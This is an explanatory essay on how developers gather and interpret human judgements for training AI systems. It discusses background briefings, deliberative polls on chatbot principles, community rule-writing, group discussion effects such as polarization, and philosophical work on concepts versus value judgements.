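A developer who records only Clara's answers sees the same change from yes to no in both cases. But if engineers later improved the system until 70 per cent of alerts were correct, Clara would want the alerts back if she had read the first briefing, but not if she had read the second. The developer can tell the two cases apart by asking her, before and after the reading, what share of alerts she expects to be correct and what share would be enough. A briefing that only corrects facts should change the share she expects but not the share she considers enough.

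If the second number changes, the developer can't say that the briefing only informed Clara. But the change isn't always manipulation. She may never have thought about what a false accusation does to a family, and she may stand by her new view after hearing the other side.

*Highlighting scientific consensus on climate change shifts beliefs* reports an experiment with more than 10,500 people in 27 countries that measured beliefs and policy support separately. People who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change adjusted their view of the consensus, believed in climate change more and worried about it more, but did not support public action more. Correcting a belief can therefore leave unchanged a judgement that seems to follow from it. Sandra Geiger, who co-led the research, adds that other studies have raised support indirectly by changing how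 people think and feel about the climate. One short message may also be too little to change a view about policy, so the result doesn't prove that support for action depends on values alone.

Similarly, neither the video nor the event reduced Tanzanians' wish to spend the gas money quickly. Sandefur and colleagues infer that this wish doesn't come from a lack of information, which is reasonable, since participants had studied how other countries managed such funds. An economist who wants the money saved would therefore have to argue with participants about priorities.

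### Who writes the briefing?

The main objection to background reading is that its writer can steer the result without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to include, which story to tell and which options to describe. Both of Clara's briefings could be entirely true. Information about carbon storage, for example, can raise or lower how risky people think it is, depending on the content.

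The blog post *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) argues that jurors need only read balanced arguments and evidence, without discussing them. It relies on Condorcet's eighteenth-century proof that a majority vote is likely to be right if each voter is more often right than wrong and makes mistakes independently. Discussion breaks that independence by spreading one person's mistake to the others. But a shared briefing also breaks it. If the briefing contains a misleading figure, everyone reads it, and recruiting more respondents will not average out the error.

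Sandefur and colleagues used the most common safeguard, an advisory panel whose members had opposing interests. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, officials and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the video's script and approved it. A policy brief from the University of Bergen also recommends balanced material and diverse experts for public events about AI.

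There is little evidence that a panel works. The Tanzanian video didn't measurably shift opinion in any direction, which could mean that it was balanced or just forgettable. To test the panel, the researchers would have had to show some people a video that no panel had approved. A panel also balances only its members' views. If all three parties share an assumption, their approval won't reveal that the script relies on it.

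Presenting opposing arguments side by side has a related weakness, because they may leave out a third position. For the child-protection question, a briefing might give the arguments for alerting the authorities and for doing nothing, but not mention that the assistant could urge the parent to call a helpline.

Varying the briefing is a more informative safeguard. The developer could ask a children's charity and a civil liberties group to write one version each, have each check the other's facts, and assign respondents to a version at random. If 62 per cent of those who read one version and 60 per cent of those who read the other want the alerts, the choice of author made little difference. If the figures are 75 and 45, answers depend heavily on who explains the question, and the developer shouldn't report the average of 60 as what informed people want. With 400 people per version, chance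 alone will often produce a gap of a few points, but rarely one above seven. The organisers in Tanzania and New Haven each used one set of materials, so their results can't show how much the answers would have changed with another author.

Poll results deserve particular care when they are included in a briefing. After the event, Sandefur and colleagues surveyed 124 members of the Tanzanian elite, such as officials, academics and staff of development banks, and showed about half of them what ordinary citizens had said. This significantly changed their answers on three of eight questions. For instance, they moved closer to the citizens' view by becoming less keen on saving the revenue, but they moved further from public opinion on foreign borrowing. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that poll results may influence people more than information about the policy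 itself. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* also warns that merely exposing the public to information can backfire.

### Reading before questions about AI

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of background reading on the answers developers use to train AI. The closest experiments each lack something needed to do this.

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a Deliberative Poll on whether public authorities should use AI to decide where refugees live, to help unemployed people into work and to inform parole decisions. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The experiment had a control group, but the researchers describe no group that only read the briefing, so the increase could have come from the briefing, the discussion or the experts. Participants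 could also have corrected their beliefs about what the systems do or become more willing to trust them, and these changes would call for different responses from a government. The poll also asked whether to use AI, not how an assistant should reply to someone.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 839 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China to choose between AI systems with different traits, and assigned each person to a medical, financial or educational setting. This kind of context makes a question clearer, but the study didn't test whether learning how such systems work or reading arguments about them affects people's answers.

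The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. A developer could put the rewritten question about the tablets to three randomly assigned groups: one with no briefing, one with a page on what the assistant can and cannot find out about a family, and one with the same page plus the best arguments for each reply. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of facts, and comparing the last two would show the effect of arguments. Asking everyone again two weeks later would show whether the informed answers last.

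Whatever the result, the developer would need to store the briefing with each answer, because otherwise the data would not show what information the answer was based on. If people had read that only 5 per cent of alerts are correct, a reward model trained on their answers would keep penalising alerts after the engineers had fixed the problem.

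## Does group discussion improve on answering alone?

The workers who compare replies for a reward model and the users who rate a chatbot's answers usually do so alone. In *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, Cooper (2023) objected that ChatGPT's feedback form let people approve or disapprove of one output at a time but gave them no way to reason with each other about how the system should behave. *Deliberation*, a structured discussion in which people exchange reasons before they answer again, is supposed to give them a way to do this.

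Discussion could change people's answers by revealing that they had interpreted the question differently, or by changing their values. Ana and Ben might discover that they had pictured children of different ages, or Ben might persuade Ana that parents should be obeyed. Surveys before and after the discussion would record only changed answers in both cases.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

The most developed method is the Deliberative Poll, the format of the Tanzanian gas experiment. In October 2023 Meta used it, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, to ask what principles should guide chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how it went:

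1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.
2. Of these, 5,476 said they would like to join an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.
3. The participants received a briefing with 38 proposals and arguments for and against them. An advisory committee had checked it.
4. They met in small groups by video over a weekend. Software ran the meetings: it managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who hadn't spoken, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the proposals.
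5. Each group wrote questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone.
6. Everyone took the survey again. In the end 1,545 people had taken part, and 1,108 controls had completed both surveys without discussing anything.

Participants in a Deliberative Poll answer the final survey individually, and the organisers don't ask groups to agree. They treat the results as *considered judgements*, answers that people stand by after learning about the issue and reflecting on it. Chang and colleagues also count unchanged answers as considered judgements, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments.

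### What shifted in the forums on AI

The table shows some of the changes on a scale from 0 to 10, after subtracting any change in the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the user's past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
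| Use the user's emotional cues to direct the conversation, if the user is informed | −0.01 | 0.62* | 0.61* | 0.15 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 0.30 | 1.01* | 0.13 | 0.39 |

German participants lowered their rating of secretly humanlike chatbots by 0.69 points over the weekend forum, but the control group, who only filled in two surveys, lowered theirs by 0.50. This suggests that the forum caused only a small part of the drop. Across 36 questions and four countries, 30 of the 144 net changes were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, so the forum changed some opinions but left most roughly the same.

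Some shifts look more like people forming a view than giving one up. Among Americans, support for restricting a chatbot with an entertaining personality to that role rose from 42.7 to 58.3 per cent. Opposition fell only from 22.3 to 19.6 per cent, while the share answering "don't know" dropped from 23.5 to 12.9 per cent. Fischhoff would expect this on an unfamiliar subject.

The wording of the proposals affected support more than the weekend of discussion did. Before any discussion, 17.1 per cent of German participants wanted chatbots to be as humanlike as possible even if the user was not informed, and 53.3 per cent wanted this if the user was informed. That gap of 36 percentage points is more than twice the largest shift in support for any proposal between the two surveys. A developer with a small budget would do well to improve the wording of its questions before spending money on moderated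 discussion.

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) also reports 1,033 controls. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have this set by default or be asked only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

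Approval of the statement that people will feel less lonely with AI fell in 2024. In 2023 it had risen in all four countries, by 0.1 points in Brazil to 10.6 in Spain. The countries and the technology were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a finding from one forum will hold in another.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the format grew into an industry project in November 2025, involving Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking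 them about it rather than inferring it from their location or language. Both accounts describe participants' final opinions but give no figures for how much those opinions changed.

None of these forums had a group that only read the briefing, so they cannot show how much of any change came from participants talking to each other.

### Rules from community discussions

In a Deliberative Poll, participants judge proposals that someone else has written. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, instead used discussion to find out what the rules should be. The researchers recruited 44 people in the United States from four historically marginalised groups: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. Each participant joined one of eight 90-minute video sessions with a professional moderator.

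The sessions covered short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Experts on online abuse listed themes, such as hints that Latino people are in the country illegally, and a language model generated conversations based on them. The researchers picked examples that were neither plainly harmless nor very toxic. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged".

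Participants rated each exchange for appropriateness and explained their rating before discussing it. After the discussion, they rated it again without showing the others. Two researchers went through their notes and turned objections into rules. For example, a participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. After merging similar rules, they had 38.

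They sorted these into categories and did the same with three sets of rules written by developers: an early list for Claude, the rules for DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow, and those for Meta's Llama 2. The table gives each category's share of each set.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
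| Humble (no unfounded assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Deferential (not seeking power) | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The communities wanted the chatbot to be less evasive and more careful with facts and context. Participants who looked at the scholarship exchange wanted it to admit that it could not judge the user's eligibility and to refer the user to someone who could. In another exchange, the chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers. One participant called this "partly correct" but said that it ignored how states "don't provide the same services to black schools". A developer working alone from a list of harms might have missed that objection.

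Still, the table partly reflects what people were shown. If eight sessions are spent on remarks about identity, many of the resulting rules will be about impartiality, and nobody is likely to propose a rule against seeking power. The shares are also based on the number of rules, not on how much anyone cares about them. Nor does a rule's inclusion show that the group agreed with it, because one person's comment could be enough, and a rule that only one researcher had noticed was also included.

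It is also hard to attribute the differences to discussion, because Bergman and colleagues simultaneously changed who answered, what they looked at and whether they talked. Interviewing the same people separately about the same exchanges might have produced much the same list. The private ratings before and after each discussion are better suited to measuring the effect of discussion, but the comparison with the developers' rules doesn't use them.

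### Moral judgements before and after talking

Research on moral questions outside AI measures the effect of discussion more directly, though not always with a control group. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting in health care*, invited 60 patients from two English general practices to two meetings, two weeks apart, in groups of five to seven. At the start, about half wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. By the end of the second meeting, many of them no longer did. The patients had also become less sure that the public's views should decide priorities, and more sympathetic to health service managers.

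The researchers concluded that surveys which give people no time to reflect may be of doubtful value. But everyone in the sample attended the discussions, so there was no comparison group. Two weeks of thought might have softened people's views about smokers without any meeting, and some people may have felt awkward about continuing to condemn heavy drinkers after discussing them in a group.

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, used far larger samples, with live audiences of 3,288 and 582 people in two countries. Each person privately rated how acceptable a controversial action was, then joined a group of three that tried to agree on a common rating.

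Groups that reached agreement often contained people with extreme views but low confidence, along with someone who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's judgement, and the researchers think they acted as mediators. This helps explain how groups agree, but it gives little evidence about whether the agreed answer was better. A middling rating can come from someone who has weighed both sides, but also from someone who thinks the action is fine in one situation and wrong in another. In the second case, the group has agreed on a rating that fits neither situation.

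In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) asked groups of four or five to judge dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. Participants answered privately, then as a group, then privately again. The groups accepted breaking the rule more often than their members' private answers would predict, whether those answers came before or after the group one.

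The collective verdict was partly a product of being in the group. The second private answers did not match it, as they should have if discussion had only improved people's understanding of the dilemma. The researchers suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of endorsing something unpleasant. In a second experiment, held online, participants were less anxious during and after the discussion, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since anxiety may have fallen for other reasons. Whatever the explanation, developers have good reason not to treat a group's verdict as its members' considered judgement.

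### Discussion among annotators

Companies could also let the workers who label data talk to each other. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had online workers classify text in two tasks, one fairly objective and one more subjective, then exchange arguments and reconsider their labels. Discussion made labels more accurate, but it didn't settle every case. Whether workers reached agreement depended on how far apart they started, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case.

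One would expect roughly this pattern if some disagreements are misreadings and others aren't. A worker who overlooked a word can be corrected in one message. But accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and there is no reference answer for whether an AI should back a parent's authority. For value judgements, the list of cases that stayed unresolved is more useful. A developer can check whether the question in each case still has two readings or the workers want different things.

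*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports effects of discussion that the before-and-after surveys could not detect. Residents of Montréal rated pictures of streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve of them, in three groups, first rated the pictures alone, then discussed them and gave a group rating. In several cases the discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice different things in the picture or revise their rating. The group ratings were not simply the average of the individual ones.

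Residents could change what they meant by "inclusivity" during discussion, because their descriptions of it covered safety, acceptance, cultural representation and whether different people feel they belong. Someone who began by looking for good lighting could finish by looking for signs in more than one language. The new rating would then measure something different under the same heading. Mushkani therefore argues that individual and group ratings are not interchangeable, and that the group's score should be kept with the reasons for it and any remaining disagreements. The study had twelve participants, so it shows that this can happen but can't estimate how often.

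Keeping only a group's verdict has another cost, and this one is pure arithmetic. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the talk to the rule, nobody changes their mind, and a developer sorts everyone into random groups of five that decide by majority. The share of groups that choose the talk is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

A reward model trained on the group verdicts would learn a score difference of about 0.77, compared with 0.41 if trained on the individual answers. The groups would appear to have made people more decided, but the increase would come only from dropping the minority's answers within each group.

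### Polarization, pressure and who turns up

The best-known objection to group discussion is that it can make people more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city.

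The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. A developer who checked only agreement between respondents would have concluded that the data had improved in both cities, and would have missed that the cities had moved further apart.

The usual explanation is that in a like-minded group most of the arguments favor one side, and hearing others agree makes people more confident. A panel of strict parents discussing the tablets would hear many reasons for the rule and few for the talk. Answering in private at the end doesn't prevent this. The Colorado participants gave their final opinions anonymously, and those opinions had also become more extreme.

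Mixing the groups seems to help. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Deliberative Poll that brought together more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend. Compared with a control group, participants' policy views moved closer together across party lines, and their dislike of the other party fell sharply. In Meta's 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues found that the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together.

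Besides mixing participants, these events had vetted briefings, experts and moderation, which the Colorado event lacked. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Mixing also has a drawback. The only African American participant in a group of six may spend the time explaining a problem, or may decide not to raise it. Bergman and colleagues put people who shared an identity in the same session so that they could speak from experience that others in the room would recognise.

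A related worry is that dominant speakers will sway the group. The audience experiment shows that a group can give extra weight to people who sound sure. There they were confident moderates, and this happened to help people agree, but a confident person with a foolish view would get the same weight. Stanford's software is meant to spread speaking time more evenly by managing the queue and prompting quiet participants. That is sensible, but every group in the forums used it, so the forums don't show how much it helped. Some participants may also have more influence than others even when everyone speaks for the same amount of time.

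Asking people for a private final answer after the discussion corrects for conformity better than for polarization. People who went along with the group to avoid an argument can retract their agreement in private, as some participants who judged moral dilemmas apparently did, but people whom the group convinced will repeat its view. Comparing the group's verdict with private answers given before and after it is therefore an easy way to distinguish conformity from polarization.

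Self-selection is harder to correct because it happens before anyone speaks. About nine in every 100 people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum took part. Chang and colleagues call the results generalisable to each country's population, and weight them by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But weighting cannot correct for participants' willingness to give up a weekend to discuss chatbots. Around 60 per cent of them had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool less than a year after its release, which suggests an unusually interested group.

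The control group doesn't solve this, and in Germany it has other problems. Around 74 per cent of the controls finished, but only 39 per cent of the people invited to the discussion did, so the two groups were left with different selections of people. Before the event, the German participants' answers differed significantly from the controls' on 13 of 36 questions. Participants started 0.70 points below the controls on national sources, the question with the largest net change in Germany, so part of their rise may have been a return to a more typical level. The results on past conversations are more reliable, because answers moved in the same direction in all four countries.

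### Did people change their minds or their reading of the question?

Of the criteria set out earlier, discussion most clearly improves factual understanding. In the 2023 forum, the share of people who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by 7.4 percentage points in Brazil and by 15.6 to 20.5 points elsewhere. Participants also had to face opposing arguments before they confirmed their answers, which comes close to endorsement on reflection. Discussion does worse on representativeness, for the reasons just given.

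There is little evidence on whether views formed in discussion are stable. In Tanzania, the effects of the event were still present when interviewers phoned weeks later, but people only partly kept to their group's verdicts on moral dilemmas when they answered privately afterwards. Chang and colleagues report only one survey after the event, which can't show whether the new views lasted. A reward model depends most on predicting later choices, but none of these experiments tested whether a principle people had discussed predicted which replies they would pick afterwards.

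It is also hard to tell which changes were changes in people's values. The street ratings are the best example of discussion changing how people interpreted a criterion. The health priorities look like the best example of a changed value, but "smoker" is also vague. Someone might picture a man who ignores his doctor before the discussion and a woman who has tried to quit six times after it, without changing their view of either. The Colorado results are hard to explain by clarification alone, since a clearer question gives no obvious reason for opinion in two cities to move in opposite directions. However, each city could have settled on its own idea of what affirmative action involves.

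A developer could separate the two by asking specified versions of the question alongside the vague one, before and after the discussion. Ana's answers might look like this:

| Question | Before | After, if talk removed an ambiguity | After, if talk changed a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's message, no ages given | Talk | Ask how old they are | Rules |
| The children are four | Talk | Talk | Rules |
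| The children are fifteen | Rules | Rules | Rules |

In the middle case, Ana's view of each child hasn't changed, but she has noticed that the message doesn't say which child it is about. In the last case, her answer about the four-year-old has changed, although she understood that question the same way both times. As with Clara and the alerts, the developer should check whether a factual belief has changed. If not, someone in the group has changed her view of what parents owe their children, and the developer should record who took part, because a different group might have persuaded her of the opposite.

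## How does asking for a value differ from asking whether a concept applies?

Suppose a seven-year-old borrows her father's phone and asks an AI assistant whether Father Christmas will still come if it rains. The assistant replies that rain has never stopped him. A developer shows this exchange to several people and asks each of them, "Is this reply deceptive?" and "Should the AI have said it?"

A person can answer yes to both questions. They may call the reply deceptive because it encourages a child to believe something false, which is roughly what the word means, and still approve of it because they think a chatbot should not spoil a child's Christmas. Someone else may answer no to both. They may think the reply is not deceptive because it only joins in a story the whole family tells, but that the assistant should have sent the girl to her father. The other two combinations are also possible,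 so a developer cannot infer one answer from the other.

People answering "Is this reply deceptive?" judge whether a concept applies, whereas people answering "Should the AI have said it?" make a value judgement. An elicitation method that improves one kind of answer may worsen the other.

### The method of cases

Philosophers have long studied concepts by describing a situation and asking whether a word applies to it, which they call the method of cases. Its best-known use concerns knowledge, which many philosophers used to define as justified true belief. In an example adapted from Bertrand Russell, Wanda looks at a station clock that shows three o'clock. The clock broke days ago, but by chance it shows the right time. Wanda has good reason to believe that it is three, and she is right, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time. They conclude that the definition leaves something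 out. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them against the definition in 1963.

*The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* (Kauppinen, 2007) explains that the aim of asking people about a case like Wanda's is to understand the concept they already use. Someone who wonders whether they are morally responsible for an act means "responsible" in the ordinary sense, and has little reason to care about a sense that a philosopher invented. Competent speakers learned the word by using it and being corrected, so their willingness to apply it to a new case is evidence of what it means, even if they can't define it. The most reliable judgements also come from people with no theory to defend, since someone who has just defended a definition of knowledge will be tempted to judge Wanda's case by it.

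A developer can use the same method to find out what people mean by "deceptive" or "medical advice". If nearly all competent speakers call a reply deceptive, that is strong evidence that the word covers it. Cases also help with moral questions, such as whether the reply is acceptable, but people may be wrong to approve of it even if nearly all of them do. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, describe how specialists in medical ethics compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and adjust both until they fit. They treat a widespread moral judgement as one reason in favour of a conclusion, which other reasons can outweigh.

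### Should people prepare before they answer?

This difference suggests having people read about or discuss an issue before asking them for a value, but not before asking whether a concept applies. A developer who asks for a value wants an answer the person would stand by after learning the facts and hearing the objections, and reading or discussion can supply both. A developer who asks about a concept wants to know how people already use a word, so their answers become worse evidence if reading or discussion changes how they use it.

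Suppose a briefing quotes a lawyer who says that advice is "medical" only if it comes from someone acting as the person's doctor. Respondents who would have said that suggesting a test for attention problems is medical advice now say that it isn't. The developer learns that respondents can apply the lawyer's definition, but not what the word means to parents who have never read it.

The argument is a good reason not to give respondents material about the word, but it isn't a good reason to withhold facts about the case. Some respondents may not know whether a test for attention problems means a short questionnaire or an appointment with a specialist. Telling them doesn't change what they mean by "medical advice", and if they aren't told, they will classify whatever they imagine. The argument also applies only if the word already has an ordinary usage to protect. Many participants in Meta's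 2023 forum had to learn what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" before they could apply the word.

A briefing can change people's values too, but they may stand by the new view, as with Clara and the alerts. When respondents change how they use a word, they become less like the public, who haven't done the reading. Montréal residents who revised what they meant by "inclusivity" during discussion may have arrived at a better standard for judging streets, but their use of the word had become less typical.

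### What competent speakers would say

Kauppinen denies that unprepared answers are the best evidence about concepts. He is criticising experimental philosophy, a movement that began in the early 2000s and tests claims about concepts by surveying the public. In one survey, Shaun Nichols described John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85 per cent of the undergraduates surveyed said that John really does understand that hurting people is wrong. Nichols took this as evidence against internalism, the theory that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motivation to avoid it.

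According to Kauppinen, when philosophers write "we would say", they mean what people would say if they were competent with the concept, considered the case under good conditions, and were influenced only by the meaning of the word. He calls answers that meet these conditions robust intuitions and other answers surface intuitions. Surveys collect both kinds of answer without distinguishing them.

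He illustrates competence with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Some people regularly forget to carry when they add large numbers. They share our concept of addition, because they would admit the mistake if someone pointed it out. Their answers alone don't reveal the rule they are trying to follow. Good conditions matter because people who are angry, bored or in a hurry misapply words they understand, and because judging an unusual case may require comparing it with several others.

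Answers can also depend on what a true statement would suggest. Gilbert Ryle claimed that people call an action voluntary or involuntary only when it seems to be somebody's fault, but "voluntary" also applies to ordinary actions such as having lunch. Saying that someone had lunch voluntarily yesterday sounds odd only because it suggests that they usually eat lunch unwillingly. A survey respondent may avoid a true answer for the same reason.

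Kauppinen also asks what to make of the 15 per cent who disagreed about John. If each answer reveals the respondent's concept, the two groups have different concepts and aren't really disagreeing, which he considers absurd. If answers don't reveal concepts, the majority's answers are no more informative than the minority's. This dilemma seems too strict, because two people can share the concept of a mountain and still disagree about whether a large hill is one. A split vote may mean that the case lies near the edge of the concept, which would be useful for a developer to know when drafting a rule.

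Kauppinen wants researchers to talk to people instead of surveying them. An interviewer could describe a man whose friend is trying to convince him that eating meat is wrong, and ask whether the friend has succeeded if the man feels no inclination to stop. Respondents who say no would then have to explain why John's case is different, and might decide that John "understands" only in a weaker sense.

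He admits that the interviewer's questions may suggest the answers, and that reflection can destroy the knowledge it draws on, since philosophers often lose confidence in their own reactions. Both admissions support the worry about contamination. He also thinks that philosophers can often rely on their own considered reactions, because they have used the words in everyday life for years. This is poor advice for an AI company, whose staff may have spent years debating "harmful" with each other and could easily have drifted from how users understand the word.

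Quick answers, including the mistaken ones, are the right data for predicting how users will read a published rule against deception. But a developer deciding what the rule ought to cover, given what people mean by "deception", has to check that respondents aren't misapplying the word, as someone who knows how to add can still get a sum wrong.

### Does thinking harder change the answer?

Kauppinen's objection would matter little in practice if careful answers turned out to be the same as quick ones. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this in five online experiments with more than 1,800 people. A control group answered in the usual way. Other participants had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering, expected double pay for the "right" answer, knew they would have to explain themselves, or solved a maths puzzle first. The researchers used four cases on which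 philosophers mostly agree and the public does not:

- *The clock.* Does Wanda know the time? This case appeared in two experiments.
- *The exam.* Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but goes blank, and finally writes 1603 without much conviction. She is right. Does she know the date, and does she believe it?
- *The film studio.* An executive adopts a profitable policy after hearing that it will also make the films better, or in another version worse, and doesn't care which. Did the executive know or believe that this would happen?
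- *The stolen theorem.* John learned at school that a man called Gödel proved a theorem, but Gödel had taken it from his friend Schmidt. Whom does John mean by "Gödel"?

Kneer and colleagues count two of their 18 comparisons with the control groups in which extra reflection made a difference. Both were in the second clock experiment, where people who expected a bonus or had to give reasons were more likely to say that Wanda knows the time, which took them further from the philosophers. But by the researchers' own statistics, only the bonus had a significant effect (p = 0.004, against 0.15 for giving reasons), and in the first clock experiment both measures had seemed to push people the other way. Overall, answers did not differ between people who responded slowly and quickly, or between people who enjoy analytical thinking and those who don't.

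These results make it unlikely that the public differs from philosophers merely because people answer hastily. In the control group for the exam, more than 80 per cent said that Kate knew the date, but only about 30 per cent said that she believed it. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Careful thought would need to have a large effect to close that gap, and the experiments would very probably have detected even a medium-sized effect.

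The experiments could have missed small effects, as the researchers acknowledge. Different people answered under each condition, so the experiments would also have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. The researchers discarded the answers of about a quarter of all participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the remaining control group was already more careful than respondents to a survey without such checks.

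Kneer and colleagues tested what they call thin reflection, meaning attention, effort and time. They did not show participants a contrasting case or ask whether their answers were consistent, as Kauppinen wants. They concede this, but object that his side cannot win by defining reflection so that no survey could measure it. For a developer, a forced delay or a bonus probably won't change answers about concepts much, but the value of a conversation remains untested. Agreement with philosophers is also the wrong measure of success for a company that wants to know what its users mean.

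If preparation helps mainly with values, moral judgements should respond to reflection more than these judgements did. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) seemed to show that they do. In one experiment, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings, which most people condemn even when they struggle to say why, and then read a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had extra time to think. In another experiment, people who first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. That is, they more often favoured the best overall result even if achieving it broke a moral rule.

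Neither finding has held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications of the sibling experiment with Czech students, both with much larger samples than the original. Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made a difference. Among 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no greater for students who had time to think. FORRT's database entry on the original paper, also titled *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two more failed replications. In one, by Boyce and colleagues (2023), people who saw the puzzles first gave no more utilitarian answers than other people.

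Other research on moral dilemmas is also mixed. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites some experiments in which time pressure made people less utilitarian, some in which it made them more so, and some in which it had no effect. A changed answer isn't good evidence of reflection either. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people who changed their judgements between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to do so again in the third. Only a small share of the changes came from people who said they had thought about or discussed the scenario.

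In these experiments, a few minutes of solitary thought changed little for either kind of question, so they don't show the contrast that the argument about preparation predicts. The event in Tanzania did change people's policy opinions, but participants there spent two days questioning experts rather than two minutes alone with an argument. The case for preparing people to answer value questions therefore depends more on giving them facts and objections they wouldn't have come up with alone than on giving them time.

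### Words that describe and judge

Many words in AI rules both describe a reply and evaluate it, which makes the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. Someone who calls a reply cruel claims that it causes suffering in a certain way, and usually also condemns it. Philosophers call such words thick concepts. Suppose an assistant tells a parent to give away a disobedient child's favourite toy. A respondent who believes in strict discipline may agree that the child will suffer but refuse to call the advice cruel because they approve of it. Their answer to "Is this cruel?" would then be a classification that partly expresses a value judgement.

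Similarly, a respondent who likes the reply about Father Christmas may hesitate to call it "deceptive" because the word implies disapproval.

Values also influence how people apply words that look purely descriptive. In a 2003 experiment that Kauppinen describes, Joshua Knobe asked people in New York's Central Park about the chairman of a company. In one version, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about the harm and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman cares just as little, and 77 per cent said that he did not help it intentionally.

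The chairman's state of mind is the same in both versions, so if "intentionally" described only that, the answers should match. Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of how people use the concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argue instead that respondents want to blame the chairman and worry that saying he didn't harm the environment intentionally would let him off. Their explanation fits Kauppinen's point about what true statements suggest.

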